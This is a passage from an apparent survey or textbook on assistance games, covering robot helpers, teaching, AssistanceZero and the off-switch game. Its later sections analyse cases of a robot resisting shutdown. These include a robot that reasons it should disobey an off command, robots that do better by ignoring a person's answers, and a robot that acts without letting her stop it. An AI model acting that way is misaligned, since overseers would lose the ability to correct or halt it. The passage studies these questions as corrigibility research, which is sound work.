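So far the robot has asked its questions and then acted. In an interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah, first author of the 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, argues that the robot shouldn't have to work in that order. In what he calls reward learning, one module works out what the person wants and another acts on the result. In assistance, a single process does both, and the robot learns about θ only because it expects the knowledge to help it act.

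His main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office and the robot can't reach her. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. But the crust is the same for all three, so an assistive robot can plan to make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask which filling she wants, and add it.

To see the benefit of the plan, suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another, and Alice will be home in an hour.

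| What the robot does | When the pie is ready | Chance of the right filling |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses and starts now | 2 hours | 1 in 3 |
| Waits to ask, then starts | 3 hours | Certain |
| Makes the crust, asks, then fills it | 2 hours | Certain |
| Knows the filling from the start | 2 hours | Certain |

The robot that makes the crust first does as well as the informed robot, apart from the bother of one question. Partial information is enough for the first hour, because the robot's best action doesn't depend on the filling. After that it needs to know which filling she wants, but nothing more about her preferences.

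According to Shah, a robot with separate modules can't form this plan because its acting module can't ask questions. Alternating ten steps of learning with ten of acting doesn't solve the problem, because the acting module still can't plan around a later answer. It might make the crust during its turn, but its plan would give no reason to leave the pie unfilled.

Shah's other example is a household robot that tries to learn all of θ. It reasonably asks when Alice likes to have dinner, but later it asks what colour she would paint her house and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All of her answers would give it information about θ. A robot that also predicts what it will be doing can see that it probably won't need to know where Alice would hide, and can wait to ask unless aliens are actually coming.

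The robot may not have to ask. In a kitchen, it can start by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. If it then sees Alice collecting the ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. A robot that learned only from complete demonstrations would have to watch her bake one pie before it could help with the next.

Shah notes that this advantage disappears if all the communication comes before all the action, because assistance and reward learning are then equivalent. He also compares only ideal agents, which he says are intractable to compute exactly, and leaves open how to build one.

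Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study a simpler case in which the robot will learn the true objective at a known later step, whatever it does. It doesn't have to choose questions, only act sensibly until then. They show that it should trade off the reward it expects now against its ability to do a range of tasks later. In the pie example, a plain crust leaves the robot able to make any of the three pies. If the right pie is worth 10, the plain crust is worth 10 on average, while a crust already filled with apple is worth about 3.3.

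*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) provides some experimental support. Its assistant suggests actions to a person who is planning a day trip or managing an inventory, and the person decides whether to take them. The assistant learns more from the person's reaction when people with different preferences would react differently, and the planning method counts this in a suggestion's favour. In simulations, people earned more reward with this assistant than with a system that first elicited their reward function and then took over.

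That result fits Shah's argument, but the comparison changed two things at once. The assistant learned as it went, and it left the decisions to the person, who could reject bad advice. A hybrid that could both advise and act on its own did better still, although it gave up some of the safety of leaving the person in charge.

### Helping without ever asking

The feeding robot described earlier acted without waiting for certainty or asking questions. It used hindsight optimisation, which Shervin Javdani, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Andrew Bagnell introduced for this kind of shared control in 2015. The robot calculated the remaining cost for each possible goal as though it were about to learn which one was right, then chose the movement with the lowest expected cost.

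Suppose two bites of food lie 4 cm ahead of the robot's fork, one 3 cm to the left and the other 3 cm to the right, so that each is 5 cm away. Moving the fork 1 cm straight ahead brings it 0.76 cm closer to both. Moving it 1 cm directly towards the left bite brings it 1 cm closer to that bite but only 0.18 cm closer to the right one, an average of 0.59 cm. If the person is equally likely to want either bite, moving straight ahead is better. Heading for the left bite becomes the better of the two moves when the robot is about 70% sure the person wants it. A system that must predict the goal before it helps would have stayed still until then, or for longer if its threshold were higher.

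The shortcut makes the calculation easy because the robot can solve the problem for each goal separately. But the robot always assumes it is about to learn the person's goal, so it places no value on gathering information. With a joystick this does little harm, because the user keeps supplying evidence whether or not the robot asks for it. In Alice's kitchen the shortcut could fail badly. Once the crust was ready, waiting another minute would always look better than guessing the filling or bothering her with a question, so the robot could wait all evening.

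### Building a house without seeing the plan

The assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained in Minecraft had far too many possible goals to plan for each one separately. It receives a reward of 1 for each correct block it places or removes, and loses 1 for each incorrect one. If it assigns probability p to a block belonging in a particular spot, placing the block there gives an average immediate reward of 2p − 1. This is positive whenever p is above one half, however uncertain the rest of the house is.

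Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO, which learns a policy directly from reward. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several modified versions built only about 7% of the house.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict what the person will do next and which type of block belongs at each location. It then searches through sequences of actions by the person and the assistant, as chess programs do, using those predictions in place of the unknown goal. The predictions change along each sequence as the simulated person acts, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn. With this method the assistant built 27% of the house. Once training was finished, it did equally well with the search switched off and the network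 choosing actions alone.

They also compared it with two assistants modelled on common ways of training language models. One predicts the person's next action and acts only when confident, much like autocomplete. The other is the same network after further training to imitate an expert human helper. The simulated builder here is more skilled than the one in the experiment described earlier.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's placing and breaking actions | Share built by the assistant |
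|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The predicting assistant has the same weakness as a robot arm that waits for a confident prediction. The imitating assistant, however, had little data to learn from, because the human helper appeared in only half of the 18 recorded episodes. With more data, imitation might do better than the table shows, although the researchers did try 540 combinations of training settings to get the best out of it.

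Simulated builders can differ from real ones, so Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a study with people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the imitating assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test).

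Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others itself. It had no way of asking how high the walls should be, but building them had much the same effect as asking, and the person answered with one action.

### When a chatbot should ask

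The value of information also applies to an assistant that can ask questions in words. Suppose someone asks a program to sort a list of customers by name, and the program estimates an 80% chance that she means by surname. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes of her time and answering a question takes one, asking saves two minutes on average, so it is worth the interruption. If the estimate is 95%, asking saves only half a minute, and the program should go ahead without asking. It should also go ahead at 80% if she can spot a mistake and have it fixed in a minute, because asking would then save only 12 seconds on average. And if the program can easily produce both lists, it can do so without learning which one she meant.

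Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, discourages language models from asking clarifying questions. People compare possible replies to a conversation, and the model learns to produce replies that they rate highly. A clarifying question helps only in later messages, so people may rate it below a confident guess. Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating the whole conversation as an assistance game instead. One language model would play a user with a task in mind, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask whenever the answer would improve the final result enough to justify the extra message. They present this as future work, so their Minecraft results don't show that it would make language models ask better questions.

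### How long to go on asking

In all these examples the robot stops early because the stakes are modest. The same rule can also lead to a very long inquiry. Shah has considered a superintelligent assistant with billions of years ahead of it. If it has a billion years and spends a thousand of them learning one fact about what people want, it gives up a millionth of its time. The delay is worthwhile if the fact has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that follows. Such a machine would keep learning until it knew people's preferences extremely well, because doing so would improve its decisions.

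The conclusion depends on how much the machine discounts the future. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, a thousand-year delay loses more than 99.99% of the value, and a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value doesn't come close to making up for that. The calculation also assumes that nothing useful happens during the inquiry. If the machine could meanwhile work on things that are good under every θ still possible, the equivalent of making the crust, it would lose less by waiting, and an even longer inquiry could be worthwhile.

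## What the human's actions can convey

A robot can learn no more about a person than her actions can convey, however long it waits. Suppose she makes one of m possible moves and the robot then responds. The robot sees only which move she made, so it can respond in at most m different ways, however well it reasons.

Suppose a person has one of four equally likely preferences, each requiring a different response from the robot, and her two possible actions serve only as signals. Whatever code they agree on, the robot has one response for each signal, so it can respond correctly to at most two of the four preferences. The best pair of policies therefore succeeds half the time, while a robot that knew her preference would always succeed. If the right response is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, the average regret is 0.5. Responding at random doesn't help, because that amounts to picking among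 codes that each succeed at most half the time.

The person can avoid the limit by making more moves before the robot responds. Two moves with two options each give four sequences, enough for all four preferences. The limit also matters less when the same response is best for several preferences. In the office-supplies game, θ has infinitely many possible values, but an informed robot uses only three responses, and the person has three moves. So m should be compared with the number of different responses the robot needs, which can be far smaller than the number of possible preferences.

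Counting gives only an upper limit. How close the person and the robot get to it depends on how the person chooses her actions and how the robot interprets them.

### Teaching by doing

A pedagogic person chooses her actions partly to inform the robot, and a pragmatic robot takes this into account when it interprets them. A literal person acts as though the robot had nothing to learn, and a literal robot assumes that she acts this way. The person at θ = 0.49 is being pedagogic when she makes one paperclip and one staple, even though she would rather have two staples.

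Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, give the example of cooking a chicken. Someone teaching a beginner might make a point of washing her hands where he can see, so that he learns to keep raw meat away from other food. In their model, the teacher imagines a literal observer and asks how much probability he would give the true reward function after each demonstration she could offer. She then chooses demonstrations with

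probability of a demonstration ∝ (observer's probability for the true reward function)^α

If α is 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she settles on the most informative demonstration.

They tested the idea on 59 people who moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching a goal they knew about, and the others earned one if a partner could tell from their path where the goal was. Two of the goals could be reached by a route that also led towards another goal or by a clearer route. People who were teaching took the clearer route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who weren't.

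In a second experiment, each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions. People who were teaching walked across several safe colours and sometimes looped between them, even though plain white tiles were always safe. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards better from their demonstrations than from those of people who were not teaching, although it was not designed to learn from teachers.

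In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) put both kinds of behaviour into an assistance game. The person in their model informs the robot only as far as this improves the result. In one example, she wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad, and she does nothing on her second turn. A pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because a pedagogic person who wanted salad would have added spinach. A literal robot that sees the same moves still gets the meal wrong.

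With four possible recipes and a person who makes some mistakes, the pedagogic person and pragmatic robot prepared the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the literal pair. When the person never made mistakes, the figures were 100% and 71%. When her choices were very noisy, they fell to 29% and 24%, so neither pair did much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports a similar gain for pairs of artificial agents. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the learner's score rose from 0.15 to 0.62 when the teacher switched from literal to pedagogic behaviour and the learner from literal to pragmatic. The score is the learner's accuracy at inferring goals multiplied by its accuracy at reaching them. The advantage was largest when demonstrations were scarce.

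### Who has to change, the person or the robot?

These comparisons changed the person's behaviour and the robot's together. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues also varied them separately, which first required a faster way to solve assistance games.

The standard method uses the coordinator described earlier, who gives the person a list with an action for each θ. With three actions and six recipes, the planner must consider 729 such lists at every step. Malik and colleagues noticed that it can avoid this because the person knows θ. Once the planner has fixed how the robot would respond to each of her actions, it can calculate her best action for each θ and discard the other lists. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more, the standard method ran out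 of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The new method also works for a person who makes mistakes, provided she is more likely to choose better actions and the planner knows how much more likely.

In one of the solutions, the person wants either a sandwich, which needs one portion of meat and two of bread, or a soup, which needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. Each player can prepare one portion per turn, and the robot starts with meat. A literal person might then prepare bread for either meal, leaving the robot unsure which one she wants. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting doesn't delay the sandwich, because it takes two turns with the robot's help either way.

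The next table gives the share of games in which the pair prepared the right meal. The games had three ingredients and four recipes, and both robots assumed that the person never makes mistakes.

| Person's actual behaviour | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects no teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, some mistakes | 96% | 97% |
| Doesn't teach, no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
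| Doesn't teach, some mistakes | 36% | 38% |

Nearly all the difference comes from whether the person teaches. When she does, even the robot that doesn't expect it performs almost perfectly. A third robot, which expects an error-prone person who isn't teaching, succeeds only about 75% of the time with a person who teaches.

Malik and colleagues then ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They told participants that the "student" robot expected teaching and that the "observer" would learn by watching them do the task as best they could. Over all the games, the student was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08), but it was significantly better when there were five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 preferred the student. The labels may have influenced that preference, and most participants were young men with technical backgrounds. Many participants said they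 had behaved much the same with both robots, and one said she had been trying to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

### When one move is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found conditions under which one move by the person lets the robot do as well as the informed robot. In their example, a person and a robot take turns building a shape out of four blocks. She places the first block and the robot puts the second on top, which leaves two possible shapes. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. She places the third block and the robot places the last. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1, so finishing the right shape with these two blocks earns 2.

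Let b be the probability that the robot gives the wide shape before she places the third block. If she wants the wide shape, she has to put this block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either place is equally good for someone building alone, so a literal robot assumes that she picks the side half the time. When it sees a block at the side, its probability for the wide shape becomes

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

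This is the most one move can achieve, and it is less than 1 unless the robot was already certain. Assuming she is more rational doesn't raise this limit, because the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake. The limit exists because the only move that suits the wide shape also suits the tall one.

However, the robot doesn't need to be certain to put its block at the side, as long as the wide shape is more likely than the tall one. After the person puts her block at the side, the probability that she wants the wide shape is 2b/(1 + b), which is above one half whenever b is above 1/3. Below 1/3, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it. If b is 0.2, a block at the side raises the probability only to 0.33, so the robot puts the last block on top. If she puts hers on top, the robot concludes that she wants the tall shape and puts the last block at the side. Both moves lead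 to the tall shape, and she gets 0, whereas a robot that knew which shape she wanted would have got her 2.

If she keeps wanting the wide shape, a literal robot that remembers earlier builds will eventually help her make it. Each block she places at the side doubles the odds that she wants that shape. The odds start at 1 to 4 and rise after her move to 1 to 2 in the first build, 1 to 1 in the second and 2 to 1 in the third, when the robot starts to help. The ceiling matters more when she wants something different each time.

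### How the robot can break the tie

A pragmatic robot can resolve the ambiguity at once. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have it imagine a person who is dealing with a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. With b at 0.2 and a fairly error-prone literal robot, their formulas give these expected values:

| Person's move | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
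| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The person who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put her block on top, because this leaves the literal robot in no doubt about her goal. The person who wants the wide shape should put hers at the side and hope that the robot makes a mistake. The pragmatic robot follows the same reasoning, so it takes a block at the side as a sure sign that she wants the wide shape. It then puts the last block in the right place for either goal and any b between 0 and 1.

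This depends on the imagined robot's mistakes. If it made none, the person who wanted the tall shape would get 2 from either move, the person who wanted the wide shape would get 0 from either, and neither would have a reason to prefer one move. If mistakes are rare, the reason is very weak. With the literal robot ten times as sensitive to differences in value, the better move is worth only about 0.0025 more. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a perfectly rational person would still act on this difference, but a real one might not notice it. They suggest that the code could instead work as a focal point, a solution that people settle on because it stands out.

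They prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies, with zero regret, when two conditions hold. First, no action can be the best signal for two goals. Second, signalling must lose no value, so each signalling action must also be part of a plan that the person and an informed robot could have used to get the most value. The blocks meet both conditions. A computer can check the conditions and find the policies in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

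The first condition isn't guaranteed. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) points out that this kind of planning picks the best signal for each goal separately, so two goals can get the same signal.

Regret is zero in the theorem because the robot can identify the person's goal from her move. The person therefore needs at least as many actions as there are goals. In the Minecraft experiment, no single action could identify one of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The office-supplies game fails both of the theorem's conditions, since many values of θ lead to the same move and some people give up a little value to signal. Its average regret is still only 0.006, so a person and robot can come very close to the informed robot's performance without meeting the conditions.

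Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open what happens when several goals lead the person to take the same action. This matters only if the robot should respond differently to those goals. The robot then needs another action from the person or has to accept some regret.

### When preferences keep changing

A person who uses an assistant every day may want something different each time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a version of the assistance game with T rounds and a new θ in each. Every round, the person acts first and the assistant responds. Neither knows at the start how the other will behave, so they have to develop a code as they go.

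Their measure of success, the assistance regret mentioned earlier, is

α × (total reward of the best pair of policies) − (total reward the two actually earned)

The best pair is the one that is best in hindsight, and α is again 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the first of the two results, assistance regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round from the 63% target approaches zero. In the second, regret grows no faster than about T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds at the first rate and 100 times as many at the second.

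In both results, the person runs an algorithm that repeatedly chooses policies for both players, and she follows her half. The assistant tries out responses to each of her actions and tracks which earn the most. Her plan must change rarely, because each change forces the assistant to relearn its part. The faster rate requires a codebook that both players have before the game begins. When her plan changes, she can then use a sequence of actions to spell out the assistant's new policy, much like Morse code.

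The 63% comes from the counting limit. An assistant that sees m possible actions can respond in at most m ways, and the pair does best when these responses cover as many of the person's preferences as possible. Each new response helps less when the existing ones already cover most preferences, and efficient algorithms can guarantee 63% of the best result for problems of this kind. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more, and the proof relies on the well-known difficulty of choosing m sets that together cover as much as possible. The proof works even if the person's actions only send signals.

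In the example with four preferences and two signals, if each preference comes up equally often, an informed robot earns 1 per round and the best pair earns 0.5. The algorithms guarantee about 0.32 in the long run, compared with 0.25 for an assistant that ignores the person. An assistant could therefore have no assistance regret and still earn her about 0.68 less per round than an informed robot would.

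The assistant also sees the reward it earned in each round. In many assistance games, that would reveal θ. If a robot made 90 staples and learned that they were worth 63, it would know that θ was 0.3. Here θ may change in the next round, so the reward mainly shows how well a response suits the people who send a particular signal. A real assistant might have to use ratings instead, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that such approval is often a poor proxy because it neglects the later effects of a decision.

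The guarantees also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game starts. With four preferences and three signals, an opponent who chose each new preference based on what the human and robot had done so far could hold them to a success rate of one half in every round. The best fixed pair of strategies would have succeeded at least three quarters of the time, so the average shortfall never falls below a quarter.

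### Do people teach the way the robot expects?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, object that a pragmatic robot may be wrong to assume that the person is trying to teach it. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and tries to infer whether it may cross the grass. If walking on the grass is fine, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic one always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits and sees her on the pavement. A literal robot becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is off limits, while a pragmatic robot becomes certain. If she just happened to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot's conclusion is much too strong.

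They prove that the average payoffs in any game with a shared reward have this order:

pedagogic person, pragmatic robot ≥ pedagogic person, literal robot ≥ literal person, literal robot ≥ literal person, pragmatic robot

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic robot does as well as possible with a pedagogic person, so a literal robot can't do better with her. Second, the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would, because that is the robot she is trying to teach. Third, the literal robot does as well as possible with a literal person, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that person. Misreading a literal person as a teacher is therefore never better than misreading a teacher as literal.

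Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations from the experiment with coloured tiles. As the proof implies, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, although this difference wasn't significant. The pragmatic robot had done better with simulated teachers, who followed the model exactly.

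One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who were asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot identified the right reward function 90% of the time, and the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still ahead, so the mixture can't be the whole explanation. They conclude that people must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is more robust to them.

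Giving the pragmatic robot a more realistic model of people, a mixture of pedagogic and literal behaviour, made no difference. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict what people do better than another model and still be worse for inferring what they want. To infer a preference, the robot needs to know how much more likely an action is under one preference than under another, and a model may predict actions well overall but get those ratios wrong. In their example, the better predictor gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the other model does, but gives the true preferences a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 under the other model.

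The experiment scored the robots on whether they guessed the entire reward function correctly, not on regret. A robot that is wrong about purple tiles loses nothing if its best route never crosses one. So the results show that the pragmatic robot identified preferences less reliably than the theory predicts, but not how much value people would have lost.

Other evidence on whether people teach is mixed. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), most people who taught others a game by demonstration played it as well as they could, and their scores didn't differ significantly from those of people playing alone (p = 0.35). Ho and colleagues found a clear difference between showing and doing, but teaching in their experiments often required only a detour across some tiles. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of better at detecting teaching. The cooking results support this, since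 a person who taught succeeded even with a robot that didn't expect to be taught.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of her is accurate. Their example with blocks illustrates this. The table gives the value of the last two blocks when b is 0.2, assuming the players make no mistakes.

| Person | Robot | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape | Average |
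|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages are in the order that Milli and Dragan proved. With a literal person, the pragmatic robot does worse on average because half of the people who want the tall shape put their block at the side, and the robot then builds the wrong shape. Those people could have got the tall shape by putting the block on top, whereas nothing a person does will get the literal robot to build the wide shape. The reply therefore holds in this example, but it only helps someone who knows, or can find out, how the robot will interpret her move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test it with people.

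A designer who cares about the average also needs to know what share of people teach. In this example, the pragmatic robot does better if more than half of people teach. If the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of only 5%, more than about 89% have to teach, because a block at the side is then much more likely to come from someone who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot.

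## Helping without settling what the person wants

A robot can be useful to a person without interpreting her every move. It can propose an action and let her decide whether the robot should take it, or it can make whatever she chooses to do easier. Both approaches leave part of the decision with the person, who knows her own preferences, θ.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot's deference to a person. A robot considering an action can take it, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0.

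| What the robot does | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets her decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Knows θ | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot that lets her decide does exactly as well as the informed robot. The robot learns from her answer only whether the action is worth more than 0, not how much more, but that is enough to make the best choice.

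The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose the action is worth u and switching off is worth 0. A person who never makes mistakes will allow the action if u is positive and switch the robot off if u is negative, so deferring to them yields the larger of u and 0. This is at least as good as either acting or switching off for every possible u, so it is also at least as good on average. A robot that thinks u could be positive or negative does better on average by deferring.

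The argument holds only if the person answers correctly, knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and can answer without delay or effort. None of these conditions is always met.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10(1 − p) + 0.4 × (−20)p = 6 − 14p

At p = 0.1 this is 4.6, still much better than the alternatives. It stays above 0 until p reaches 3/7 (about 43%), after which the robot should switch itself off without asking.

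How much error the robot should accept in the person's answers depends on how sure it already is. If she is wrong 10% of the time, deferring to her is the best choice as long as the robot's probability that the action is good is between about 18% and 95%. At 99%, acting is worth 9.7 on average and deferring only 8.9. Even if she said no, the robot would still put the chance that the action is good at about 92%, so it would conclude that she was probably mistaken.

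In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove similar results for a robot that learns a person's preferences from her choices between pairs of options. Deferring to her is always optimal if she never errs and the robot is uncertain, and never optimal if she sometimes errs and the robot is certain. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her preferences never deferred. Three others kept an approximate record of their uncertainty, and their decisions differed little from one another. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none.

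Smitha Milli and co-authors showed in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can do better for her than one that follows her literal orders. In the example above, with p = 0.1, an informed robot that ignored her answers would get her 1.4 more on average than one that obeyed them. Milli and co-authors still suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience, since a robot's model of the person may be wrong too.

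### When asking has a price, or the game goes on

A robot that is 99% sure what a person wants gains little by deferring to her, even if she never errs. Deferring is worth 9.9 and acting 9.7, so the information she would provide is worth 0.2, and the robot should go ahead if interrupting her would do more harm than that. A household robot clearing fifty dishes from a table, for example, shouldn't ask permission for each one. When Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for every message, a robot that is certain of the person's preferences never defers, even if she never makes mistakes. They advise anyone who values her role as supervisor not to penalise the robot for contacting her.

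The original game also ends after one decision. Suppose instead that the robot has a second action it could propose, which is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20. Proposing it and letting her decide would be worth 5 on average. If she rejects the first action and tells the robot to switch off, then by its own reckoning it should disobey, because it expects her to gain more if it stays on, does nothing, and then proposes the second action.

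A robot can have reason to resist being switched off if the person can only approve its proposed action or switch it off, because switching it off then has to mean both "not that" and "stop altogether". If she can also reject the action but leave the robot on, and she never makes mistakes, she will switch it off only when nothing else it might propose is worth having. The robot then has no reason to resist. If she does make mistakes, the problem can return, because the robot may decide that she pressed the wrong button.

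### When the robot knows something she doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), drop the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot writes code for the job that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Only the robot knows which it has written.

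| Her version | Legacy code runs | Modern code runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the robot always asks her, she has to answer without knowing which code it wrote. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she says no. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2, so she says yes. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average over the two versions.

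The pair can do better if the robot runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. With modern code, the person says no to version 1.0 and yes to version 2.0, which averages 2.5. The overall average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that this is optimal, so in this example a robot that fully shares the person's goals should sometimes act without giving her a chance to stop it, even though she never makes a mistake.

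In this example, θ is her version, and a robot that knew her version would get 2. The regret is therefore 1 if the robot always defers and 0.25 if it defers only about modern code. If the robot could tell her which code it had written, it could always defer and the regret would be zero. More generally, the robot loses nothing by always deferring if nothing it has observed would add to what she knows.

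Garber and colleagues show that a robot can defer less often when the person is better informed, though we might expect it to defer more. This variant has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| Her version | Type A runs | Type B runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the robot to ask about both types. She agrees only on version 2.0, and the average is 1. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the robot to run type A without asking and ask about type B. She can then infer from a request that the code is type B, so she can refuse it on version 1.0 and accept it on the other two. The average rises to about 1.33. If the robot still asked about both types, the average would be about 1.17.

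How often a robot defers to a person is a poor measure of how well it serves her. The example also requires her to understand what a request implies. Garber and colleagues prove that if she ignores this, giving her more information can leave her worse off. They add that deference may matter beyond the payoffs in the model, because a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differences in belief of this kind also undermine their own guarantee.

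### A robot with nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is uncertain about what the person wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that once the robot has learned everything it can from her, it gains nothing by leaving a decision to her. If she then tries to switch it off, it has already taken into account anything it could learn from her attempt. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

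One reply is that a robot that has correctly learned all of a person's preferences has no need to defer to her, because it will do what she wants anyway. The informed robot is in this position, and when the person sometimes errs, it does better by ignoring her.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a robot can be certain and wrong. Ryan Carey's 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* argues that it can. If programmers make an error in the set of reward functions or the starting probabilities they give the robot, it may lose its incentive to follow a shutdown command.

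The off-switch game lets us compare the two risks. Suppose the robot is certain whether the action is good, but is wrong with probability e. If it follows its own judgment, the person gets 6 − 14e on average. If it defers to her and she is wrong with probability p, she gets 6 − 14p on average. The robot should therefore defer whenever it is wrong more often than she is. With e = 0.2 and p = 0.1, deferring gets her 4.6 instead of 3.2.

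However, the robot can't make this comparison, because it is certain and so takes e to be 0. Its designers could estimate e by testing the robot on decisions whose results they can check. If the robot is wrong more often than the people it serves, the designers have a reason to build it to defer regardless of how confident it is.

Benavoli and colleagues propose putting the shutdown instruction on a separate level from the robot's other goals. The robot ranks its options first by whether they follow the instruction, and compares their other benefits only when they tie. No number of tasks can then outweigh the instruction, whatever the robot learns about the person's preferences for those tasks. A bonus for following the instruction would not guarantee this. If the bonus is 100 and each task the robot could finish by ignoring the instruction is worth 10, the bonus outweighs nine tasks but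 not eleven.

Under this rule, the person bears the full loss if she presses the button by mistake. The rule also assumes that switching off is safe, but an aircraft's autopilot is safe to switch off only if a pilot is ready to take over. Benavoli and colleagues think the rule suits shutdown because the instruction is so clear. Giving the same priority to "do not kill" might stop a robot from ever driving a car, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They leave open how to build such priorities into a real system.

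### Preferences that don't rank everything

So far, θ has given every option a single number. Benavoli and colleagues argue that using a single number itself threatens deference, because a person may have several aims and no fixed way of trading one against another.

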